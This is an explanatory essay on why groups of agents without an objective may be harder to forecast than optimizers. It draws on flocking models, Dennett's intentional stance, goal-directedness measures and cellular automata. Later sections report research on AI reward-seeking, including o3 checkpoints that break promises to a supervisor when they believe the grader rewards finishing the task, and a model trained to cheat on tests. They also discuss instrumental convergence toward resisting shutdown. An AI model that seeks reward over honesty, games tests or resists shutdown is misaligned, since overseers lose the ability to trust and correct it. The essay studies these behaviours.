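# Why groups of agents without an objective can be harder to predict than optimizers

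## What does it mean for a group of agents to have no objective?

An *objective* is a ranking of outcomes in which a system's behaviour tends to lead to the higher-ranked ones. An *optimizer* is a system that reaches highly ranked outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. A driver heading for an airport is an optimizer. Both the driver and a flock of birds wheeling over a field are hard to follow from one moment to the next, but the flock has no particular destination, and each bird just adjusts to its neighbours. A flock, a market or a crowd of AI programs may have no objective as a group, even when every member has one, and many people think this makes such groups harder to predict.

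The driver example comes from *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot guess whether the friend driving will turn left or right at the next junction, but can be confident that the car will reach the airport. The passenger would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took different roads. The passenger only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. By contrast, an astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and running a model forward step by step.

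Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, created the best-known artificial flock. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), he gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. The result was what he called "happy aimless flocking". After a random start the program was deterministic, but Reynolds still did not know how a run would turn out.

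### States, trajectories and attractors

Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, has terms that describe both examples. A system's *state* is everything one needs to know about it now to work out what happens next. For a ball rolling in a bowl, the state is its position and velocity. The *update rule* turns the present state into the next one, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. For the ball, the rule is Newton's law of motion with gravity and friction included. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states the system passes through.

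Friction brings the ball to rest at the bottom of the bowl. That resting state is an *attractor*, which is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states that lead to it. The ball's basin includes every state in which it is inside the rim and moving too slowly to fly out. These are working definitions. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found that mathematicians did not agree on the most useful definition of an attractor, and proposed another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists attractors that are loops with a regular pattern but no fixed period, like the tides, and attractors on which the values never seem to repeat, which is where chaos occurs. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth forever and have no attractor.

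One can sometimes show that a system will settle without computing its trajectory. The ball's energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + mgh$, can only fall, because friction removes some of it whenever the ball moves. A quantity that falls, or rises, along every trajectory until the system settles is called a *potential function*. Height alone doesn't qualify, because it increases as the ball climbs the far side. Since energy does qualify, one can look for the ball's resting place by finding where its energy is lowest.

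A flock has the same ingredients in larger numbers. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, stripped the idea down to a single rule. Particles move at constant speed across a square whose opposite edges join up. At each step every particle takes on the average heading of all the particles within a fixed radius $r$, itself included, plus a random error:

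$$\theta(t+1) = \langle \theta(t) \rangle_r + \Delta\theta$$

Three numbers describe each particle, two for its position and one for its heading, so the state of a flock of 300 particles is a list of 900 numbers. When the density of particles is high and the error is small, they all end up moving in the same "spontaneously selected direction", although the rule doesn't specify which one.

Without the random error, the flock's attractor includes every common heading. Once every particle points north-east, for example, averaging keeps it pointing north-east. *Multi-agent coordination using nearest neighbor rules* (2004) sets out to prove that, in a large class of such averaging models, all headings converge on a single one whatever the starting headings. An observer who knows this can predict that the flock will align, but needs the starting state to predict the direction.

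A potential function is harder to find for the flock than for the ball. If all the headings lie within a narrow arc, the width of the arc works as one, because an average of headings stays within their range and so the arc never widens. This reasoning fails when the headings point in all directions. *Directional Bounded-Confidence Matrix Alignment in Vicsek Flocking* (2026), which treats a more elaborate version of the model, guarantees convergence only for flocks that start nearly aligned, and leaves finding a potential function for other flocks to future work.

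Having an objective is a matter of degree. A ball that reliably ends at the bottom of a bowl is at best a very feeble optimizer, because it gets there from different starting points but tolerates little disturbance. If it meets a ridge, it stays behind it, whereas a driver who meets a closed road turns round. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised the similar case of pinball, where the ball's path is very hard to calculate but everyone knows it will drop into the hole, and nobody credits gravity with genius. Another reader replied that gravity does not let water flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

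### Goals of the members and goals of the group

An *objective-free group* is a set of interacting agents whose joint behaviour follows from their update rules and is not chosen to meet a group objective. Vicsek's particles are the clearest example, since they have no goals. Boids are less clear, because one could call staying near flockmates a small goal.

The members may also have goals of their own and no shared one. The group as a whole then has no objective, just as a cloud of particles has none. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of a financial market in which every agent wants to maximize its own profit. The traders' goals are worded the same way, but each pursues its own profit even when that hurts the others or the market. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, worry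 that AI assistants could likewise each act competently for their own users while the results are poor for everyone.

A group does have an objective when its members share a goal. Lee and colleagues contrast the market with a software team of three AI agents, a planner, an executor and a reviewer, which exist only to get the code written. Reynolds's flock shows that a small addition can be enough to give a group an objective. The birds follow three rules, which give them no destination. To make the flock useful in films, Reynolds added a "migratory urge" that steers every bird towards a target point, so an animator can lead the whole flock by moving the point.

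Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as words. A group of them may or may not have an objective, depending on what people ask of them. The survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes small teams, some with fewer than ten agents, that work towards defined objectives from social simulations in which tens to millions of agents interact "without predefined global objectives". van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish role-based from emergent interaction. Agents that share an environment but no task therefore have no objective as a group. It is less certain whether each agent has a goal of its own, but the group lacks an objective either way. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation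 Intelligent Systems?*, side with critics who see no goal-directedness in these systems apart from the prompts they receive.

### A shared canvas with nothing to achieve

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, reports on AI agents that shared an environment with no task and no way to win. The environment was the Poietic Generator, which Auber devised in 1986 for human participants. Each person controls one square of a common picture, sees the whole picture, and gets no theme or score. At a public session in the Centre Pompidou in Paris, one man left his square black and did nothing more. Everyone else soon rearranged their patterns around it.

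Since 2024 Auber has run the device with nine to twenty-five language-model agents at a time, in sessions of about an hour. Each agent controls a grid of 20 by 20 pixels. At every cycle it receives a description of the full canvas and a request to observe what is happening and do something together with the others. Auber hoped the agents would produce some noise and then shared forms, as human groups tend to. Instead each agent drew its own elaborate design and justified it at length, and the canvas looked like a collage. Auber attributes this partly to the commercial interest of the companies that charge for computation. Auber did not test that idea in the sessions, and a trained habit of giving long, polished answers could explain the same behaviour.

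Auber then set a word limit. Agents that could describe the emerging picture within the limit were free to act on their descriptions. The rest had to copy a neighbour. Forms became simpler and spread across the canvas, and some agents were copied more than others.

Next, a criterion replaced the limit. A separate observer agent computed $U = C_w - C_d$, the complexity of producing the picture minus the complexity of describing it, and reported it to the drawing agents. $U is high when a picture is complex to produce but simple to describe. The agents began to complete one another's fragments, and several of them together turned an oval beside a cat-like shape into a cat drinking milk. In the last phase, Auber also scored each agent on its predictions and showed the ranking to all of them. A loose hierarchy formed. Other agents imitated the accurate predictors, which made the canvas easier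 to predict and kept the leaders in front until a new motif appeared elsewhere and other agents took the lead.

Strictly speaking, the group had no objective only in the sessions before $U$ was introduced. After that, every agent was working to raise the same number, so the group had a goal even though nobody had specified a picture. The public ranking may also have created the hierarchy. Auber concedes that the ranking may have amplified it, but points out that unequal copying had already appeared under the word limit, before any ranking existed. He did not control for an agent's position on the canvas or its place in the prompt sequence, and he calls the results suggestive.

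### Trajectory, outcome and statistics

A forecast of such a group can be about its exact trajectory, its final outcome, or its statistics over many runs. The exact trajectory is the full sequence of states, such as every pixel at every cycle or every particle's position and heading at every step. The final outcome is where the system ends up, such as which attractor it reaches or which of the possible headings a flock settles on. The statistics are averages and frequencies, such as how often each outcome occurs, and they may not be enough to predict any single run.

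Succeeding at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at the others. The passenger on the way to the airport knows the outcome but not the trajectory. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, Yudkowsky notes, a simple formula gives the face at any minute, so the whole trajectory is predictable.

In Vicsek's flock the position is different again. The trajectory depends on all the starting numbers and on every random error along the way. The final heading is anybody's guess until the flock begins to align, as no direction has an advantage over any other. The degree of alignment, by contrast, is quite regular. Vicsek and colleagues measured it as

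$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

which is the length of the average velocity divided by the speed $v$ of a single particle. It is close to 0 when the headings are scattered and close to 1 when they agree. As the noise $\eta$ (the width of the range of random errors) rises towards a critical value $\eta_c$, alignment falls away roughly as $(\eta_c - \eta)^{0.45}$. At a density of 0.4 particles per unit of area they put the critical value at about 2.9, on a scale where $2\pi$ means completely random headings. Near the transition, where fluctuations are largest, five runs from different starts still gave statistical errors of only about 5%. They obtained all these figures by simulation, however, so regular statistics do not in themselves amount to a shortcut.

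Groups of language models show something similar, though more roughly. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents a shared text store and told them little more than "Explore and play!" The agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next, and whatever they stored decayed and vanished after about 16 cycles. Ten runs of 100 cycles produced very different writings. A language model asked to label the runs named one "Clockwork Metaphysicists" and another "Bureaucrats of the Void". Yet in every run the agents came up with the idea of naming entries after the cycle number, and they managed the store in one of three ways. In four runs they collected text in a few large entries, in four they wrote new structured entries each cycle, and in two they spread text across many descriptive titles, 1,690 of them in one case. They wrote new entries each cycle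 in three of the five runs that included Anthropic's Claude, and in one of the five that didn't. Ten runs are far too few to establish the odds, but a statistical forecast would be about regularities of this kind.

### The argument

The case for thinking that groups without an objective are harder to predict than optimizers has four steps:

1. A competent optimizer's goal tells an observer where it will end up, even if the route is unknown.
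2. An objective-free group has no goal to read.
3. Many such groups allow no other shortcut, and they amplify small errors in what the observer knows about their present state.
4. So one can forecast them only by simulation, that is, by running the rules step by step.

Versions of steps 3 and 4 are common. Stanford University's course page *Boids* (2008) calls the long-term behaviour of a whole flock difficult, if not impossible, to predict. Lee and colleagues make the milder claim that one cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual agents alone. The steps are also not all about predicting the same thing. Step 1 is about outcomes, whereas amplified errors first damage forecasts of the trajectory. The conclusion does not specify which kind of forecast requires simulation.

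Some would add a fifth step, which is the most disputed. They argue that if the only way to find out what a group will do is to run it, nobody can vouch for its safety beforehand, so it is more dangerous than an optimizer whose goal is known. Auber similarly argues that a network of individually well-aligned agents can still produce harmful behaviour that can't be attributed to any one of them. But one could just as easily conclude that a group with no objective is less dangerous, since it has nothing to pursue at anyone's expense and no reason to work around people who try to stop it.

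## How does knowing a goal help to forecast behaviour, and when does it fail?

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* uses a chess example to show what we learn from knowing an agent's goal. Garry Kasparov, world champion for many years, plays Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. He can only guess that either player will make the best move he can find himself, so in any given position his guess is the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of the outcome. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

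As with the drive, this forecast requires very little information about the present. Someone betting on Kasparov can ignore the board unless he has already lost his queen, but they need to know what he wants and how good he is at getting it. Step 1 of the argument, the forecast from a goal, relies on both.

A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in being able to predict an outcome but not the actions that produce it. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature for as long as the thermostat works. It is much harder to predict when the heating will come on, because the thermostat holds the temperature steady by adjusting the heating to the weather and the number of people in the room.

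Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts it with two others. From the *physical stance*, we work out what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

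Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can compute the movement of every particle. Both hear Mrs. Gardner on the phone with someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to compute a great deal more, including how the car brakes at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. Similarly, someone who recognised a chess program among the cells of the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, could forecast its behaviour by reasoning about chess and ignore the cells.

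The intentional stance seldom predicts exact actions. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the stance narrows the options without identifying the move a player will make. It also doesn't predict exactly which stocks a trader will buy, although one may be quite sure that a particular trader won't buy utilities today.

### Why the details drop out

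*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes the systems for which such forecasts work. An *optimizing system* resembles an optimizer, but it has a small set of target states instead of a ranking, and its basin of attraction must be much larger than that set. A building site with its workers is an example. If someone knocks down a few walls, the builders put them up again, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint.

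Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess $x$ and repeatedly moves it a short way down the slope of $f(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2$, which is zero at $\sqrt{2}$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.001\, f'(x_t)$$

If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at $\sqrt{2}$, because each step shrinks the error. Call the error $e_t = x_t - \sqrt{2}$. Close to the target the slope is about $16\,e_t$, since $f''(\sqrt{2}) = 16$, and therefore

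$$e_{t+1} \approx (1 - 0.016)\, e_t = 0.984\, e_t$$

When two runs start 0.1 apart, the gap between them shrinks to about a hundred-millionth after 1,000 steps. Because the runs converge, a forecaster can predict where they end without knowing exactly where they started.

This only works inside the basin. With these settings, a start at −1 leads to $-\sqrt{2}$, and from 100 the steps overshoot further and further and the program never settles, although Flint treats any starting number as good enough. Some systems have no such basin. If someone nudges one of several moving billiard balls, the balls come to rest in quite different places than they would have otherwise. A satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one, but the difference doesn't grow uncontrollably.

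Adding a mind, or something like one, to a system can widen the basin but also make the forecast more fragile. In Flint's example, a robot has the goal of getting a ball to the bottom of a valley. The robot makes the ball more certain to arrive, since it can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. But flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this *retargetability*, meaning that a microscopic change can give the system a different target that it reaches just as well. A forecaster may therefore be very wrong about the valley and still predict where the ball ends up, but a tiny mistake about the goal can make the forecast the opposite of what happens.

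### How far a goal narrows things down

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on this kind of steering. One lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the optimizer's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its *optimization power*, in bits, is

$$-\log_2\left(\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}\right)$$

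*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes, which is a share of 2/8 and a power of 2 bits. Suppose a car could be in any of a million places after an hour, all equally likely if nobody steered, and it ends up in the place the driver ranks highest. The share is one in a million and the power is $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$ bits. Each bit is one halving, and it takes about 20 halvings to get from a million places down to one.

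A forecaster who knows the goal, and knows that the driver is this good, can rule out the same 999,999 places in advance. How many possibilities remain depends on how finely one describes the outcome. If the outcome also includes where every other car in the city ends up, there might be $2^{50}$ possibilities, and ruling out all but the best millionth would still leave about a billion.

The number also depends on the baseline. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) questions what would count as a million random tries. If the car was already on a motorway that leads only to the airport, treating every place in the city as equally likely greatly overstates the driver's influence on where it ends up. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore includes a default distribution of the outcomes expected if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

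Yudkowsky adds that attributing goals to a system is useful only if it improves predictions. Saying that a coin wants to come up heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. An observer who doesn't know a system's preferences must use some of the evidence to infer them, and some more to infer how powerful the system is, so only successful predictions beyond that evidence count in favour of the description. Dennett makes the same point with a lectern. One could describe it as a rational agent that wants above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world, and correctly predict that it will stay put, but the description adds nothing to what everybody already knew.

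### Measuring whether a goal predicts behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates which of two explanations is more probable for the path of a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the *device* explanation, the triangle reacts to whatever is in the cell in front of it and to its own last move. In the *agent* explanation, it heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some mistakes. Each explanation gives a probability for every next move, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole path. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the one that gave the path a higher probability is now more likely.

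When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device explanation as under the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation fitted better by a factor of over 900. That factor was nearly 100,000 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was so hard to reach that arriving at all was strong evidence for an agent. A path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another fitted the device explanation better until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goal.

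Both explanations predicted 100 random moves worse than a uniform guess, which gives each of the four directions a probability of one quarter every time. In negative log probability, where lower is better, the device explanation scored 141.6, the agent explanation 144.1 and the uniform guess 138.6.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal directly with chance. For a given goal $U$ they construct a family of model agents, one for each level of success from hopeless to perfect, each behaving as randomly as that level allows. They then find the one that best predicts the observed behaviour and subtract the score of a purely random guess. The result is the *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

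$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^*(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the observed behaviour, $\pi^*$ ranges over the model agents, $o_D$ is what the agent can observe at decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has there.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model agent does the same, and its average score is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A random guess scores $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

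MacDermott and colleagues also tried MEG on an agent in a grid world with a cliff along the top. The agent's MEG fell towards zero as its behaviour became more random. More surprisingly, the MEG of an agent that played perfectly fell when they enlarged the goal region. Many ways of behaving succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

These measures don't quite test step 1. They score predictions of single actions, so a driver with many equally good routes to the airport would score lower than one with a single good route, even though both are equally sure to get there. The measures also assume that the observer can work out what the goal requires at each point. A computer can do that for a small grid, but Yudkowsky can't do it for Kasparov's chess, so he predicts only the result.

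Goal-based accounts also treat the agent as if it were alone. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add a second mouse to the grid and let each see the other's actions. If the mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's. When one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to work out which. One can look for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own behaviour, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. So a second agent can make the goal-based account impractical to compute even if both agents have clear goals.

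Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well some formal model fits, and is not an objective property. Dennett would partly agree. He thinks people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether its predictions succeed is a matter of fact. Forecasters can therefore rely on the stance where its predictions succeed, even if goal-directedness is not an objective property.

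### When nobody knows the goal

The passenger knows where the car is going because the friend offered a lift to the airport, but an unfamiliar system's competence alone doesn't reveal its goal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the destination as a free parameter. Two minds that are very good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, but two that are very good at steering it may steer in opposite directions, like the generals on either side of a war.

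Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting the behaviour of advanced AI, consider three things a system's goal might be. First, it might be a summary of what the system tends to do, in the sense that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them. Forecasting behaviour from the goal would then be circular. Second, it might be something the system learned in training, in which case its makers can't be sure what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors, and may start painting the ground once it gets red paint. Third, engineers might have written the goal in by hand. That would solve the problem, but nobody builds the most promising systems that way.

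A goal inferred from a hundred chess games can predict the result of the next game, which was not part of the evidence, so the charge of circularity goes too far. The real difficulty is that two goals can fit everything the robot has done so far but predict different behaviour as soon as it finds the paint.

Even the goal of a mouse in a grid can be ambiguous. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only secure it for later, and whether it might be trying to stave off hunger. Orseau and colleagues avoided such questions by allowing only four goals, one per balloon. Even then, in the run where the triangle changed goals, the calculation settled on the green balloon only after the triangle had entered the corridor in the middle of the grid.

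A deeper ambiguity arises if the agent may be irrational. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Reversing both the goal and how the agent pursues it gives a description that fits the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. MEG has this ambiguity built in, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as one that always runs towards it.

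But this ambiguity matters less for forecasting than the robot's does. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, a forecaster doesn't need to know which is true, although someone who wants to help the loser get what they want does. The problem for a forecaster is descriptions that agree about past behaviour but disagree about future behaviour.

### Loose goals, weak optimizers and rivals

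Knowing an agent's goal doesn't help to predict its choice between actions that serve the goal equally well. A passenger who knows that a driver cares only about reaching the airport on time can predict where the drive will end, but not whether the driver will jump a red light on the way, because a careful drive and a reckless one can both achieve the goal. Someone who asks whether a powerful optimizer is safe is probably asking about such side effects, so a confident forecast of the outcome may not answer their question.

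The optimizer may also be too weak to reach its goal. A thermostat won't keep a room at 20°C if the boiler is too small for a cold winter. Dennett admits that the intentional stance fails when people are confused enough, for instance when they seem to hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves. There may then be no fact about exactly what they believe or want, which leaves nothing definite to base a forecast on.

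Competence is also relative to the opposition. Kasparov's win is predictable because Mr. G is weaker. If two equally strong players meet, knowing that both want to win doesn't help predict which of them will. We can still predict that neither will give away a queen for nothing, because that follows from the goal they share, but the result now depends on details of play that the forecast was supposed to make unnecessary. This limits step 1 and matters for the comparison with groups, because knowing an agent's goal lets us predict an outcome only if the agent can overpower the other influences on that outcome.

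### Subgoals that many goals share

Some behaviour may be predictable even if the final goal is unknown. Drivers on their way to different cities all stop for fuel. Similarly, a capable AI system might seek money, computing power and access to other systems because they are useful for almost any goal. It might also try to avoid being switched off or given a different goal, since either would usually stop it from achieving its current one. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to share subgoals like these.

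MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about a single agent. Suppose its decisions can affect its target only through certain intermediate states, as a mouse can get the cheese only by standing in the right place. Then its MEG for those states is at least as high as its MEG for the target, when each is measured over all possible preferences. An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants next week can therefore still look for signs of what it is steering towards tomorrow. The theorem doesn't show that different agents have to pass through the same intermediate states, which instrumental convergence requires.

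Some researchers use other theorems to argue that artificial agents will tend to seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes how much these theorems establish. Any claim about most possible goals also depends on how one counts goals, and developers don't choose their systems' goals at random. Pursuing a subgoal takes time and resources, so an agent with a modest goal may have no reason to acquire more money, just as a driver with half a tank and a short trip has no reason to stop for fuel.

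Even where the idea holds, it supports only a coarse forecast. Someone who knows that a driver will need fuel can predict a stop at a petrol station, but not the destination. A coarse forecast can still be valuable. If an AI system will resist being switched off whatever its final goal is, its operators would like to know that long before they discover the goal.

### How definite are the goals of current AI systems?

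Step 1 covers only competent optimizers, so its practical value depends on how far real systems fit the description. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that a language model doesn't begin as an optimizer, and that developers have to train it to act as one. They asked whether models fail consistently, as a system with the wrong goal would, or haphazardly. To find out, they generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

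$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its wrong answers are scattered. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where all errors are consistent, to 1, where none are.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This doesn't seem to be only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length, the longer half was more incoherent, although about as accurate. They found the same pattern in the programming tasks.

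Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. Averaging over several attempts made errors more consistent, and so did allowing more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

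That is a long way to extrapolate from models of 2025, which have since had several generations of successors. Error-incoherence is also a share of a model's error, not a measure of its overall unpredictability. A model that is right 99 times out of 100 is easy to forecast, even if nobody can guess what its mistakes will be. The researchers chose the target they measured bias against, so a model with a steady goal of its own could look incoherent if that goal led it to different answers on different runs.

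Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the goal of getting reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers intended or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it learned.

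The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They used documents because describing the grader in the model's instructions might have revealed that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

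They did this with an early and a late stage of the training run behind OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

We can use these rates to test step 1. Suppose both beliefs are equally common and an observer has to predict whether the model will keep its promise. At the early stage, the observer does best by always predicting that it will, which is right 68% of the time, and knowing what the model believes about the grader doesn't help. At the late stage, an observer who doesn't know the belief can be right at most 52% of the time, while one who does is right 89% of the time. In this one situation, reinforcement learning made the model harder to forecast for observers who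 didn't know what it was aiming for and much easier for those who did.

The effect extended beyond promises to coding style. Højmark and colleagues also instilled beliefs about which style the grader preferred, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. Over the training run, the model increasingly favoured the grader's preference, while its choices between the preferences of other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

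These results also call for caution because the o3 models were intermediate versions and the size of the trend varied across evaluations. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may show in one setting but not in another.

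The two studies' findings are compatible. A model can have a strong tendency to do whatever it thinks will earn a high score and still make scattered mistakes when a task is long and hard. An observer can use that tendency to forecast its behaviour, but also needs to know what the model believes about its grader, because the same model can switch from keeping nearly all its promises to breaking most of them when that belief changes. Højmark and colleagues add that if no grader is present, such a model has no approval to pursue, so that goal no longer guides its behaviour. The forecast would then fail in unsupervised settings, where people need it most.

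## What is computational irreducibility, and what does it rule out?

An observer who can't forecast a group from a goal may still find another shortcut, such as a formula or a potential function. Step 3 of the argument is that many groups without an objective have no such shortcut. This claim usually rests on *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with much less computation than running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea in the 1980s while studying cellular automata.

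A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all change state together, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, every cell is either live (1) or dead (0), and a cell's neighbours are the ones immediately to its left and right. A cell and its two neighbours have eight possible arrangements, and a rule gives the cell's next state for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ of these *elementary* rules. Each rule is named by the number its eight results form in binary.

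| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next state under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next state under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A cellular automaton is about as pure an example as possible of a group without an objective, since neither the individual cells nor the row as a whole has goals. An observer knows the rule and the starting row exactly. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram uses this exact knowledge to distinguish irreducibility from chaos. Chaos makes forecasts fail when information about the starting state is incomplete, whereas an irreducible process takes just as much work to predict even with complete information.

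### A rule with a formula and a rule without one

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbours is live. If each new row is written below the last, a cell is the sum of the two cells diagonally above it, recorded as 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Each number in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it, so if the first row has a single live cell, the live cells after $t$ steps match the odd numbers in row $t$ of the triangle. For example, row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which has two odd numbers, so two cells are live after four steps.

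To count the live cells in a later row, write $t$ in binary. The entry $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd exactly when $k$ has ones only in places where $t$ has them too. One can build every such $k$ by keeping or dropping each of the ones in $t$, which gives two choices per one:

$$\text{live cells after } t \text{ steps} = 2^{\,\text{number of ones in } t}$$

In binary, 1000 is 1111101000, which has six ones, so 2^6 = 64 cells are live after 1,000 steps. Simulating those steps takes about a million cell updates, while the formula only requires counting the ones in a ten-digit number. After a million steps, 128 cells are live, and a simulation would need about a trillion updates to get that number.

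Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. From a single live cell, its first rows contain 1, 3, 3, 6, 4 and 9 live cells, but nobody has a formula that continues the sequence. If $l$, $c$ and $r$ are the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, the rule is

$$c_{\text{next}} = l + c + r + cr \pmod 2$$

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) points out that without the last term this would be Rule 150, which mathematicians understand completely. With that term, the column of cells below the starting cell looks random. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether live and dead cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding its $n$th cell takes work at least proportional to $n$. Finding that cell by running the rule directly takes about $n^2$ updates.

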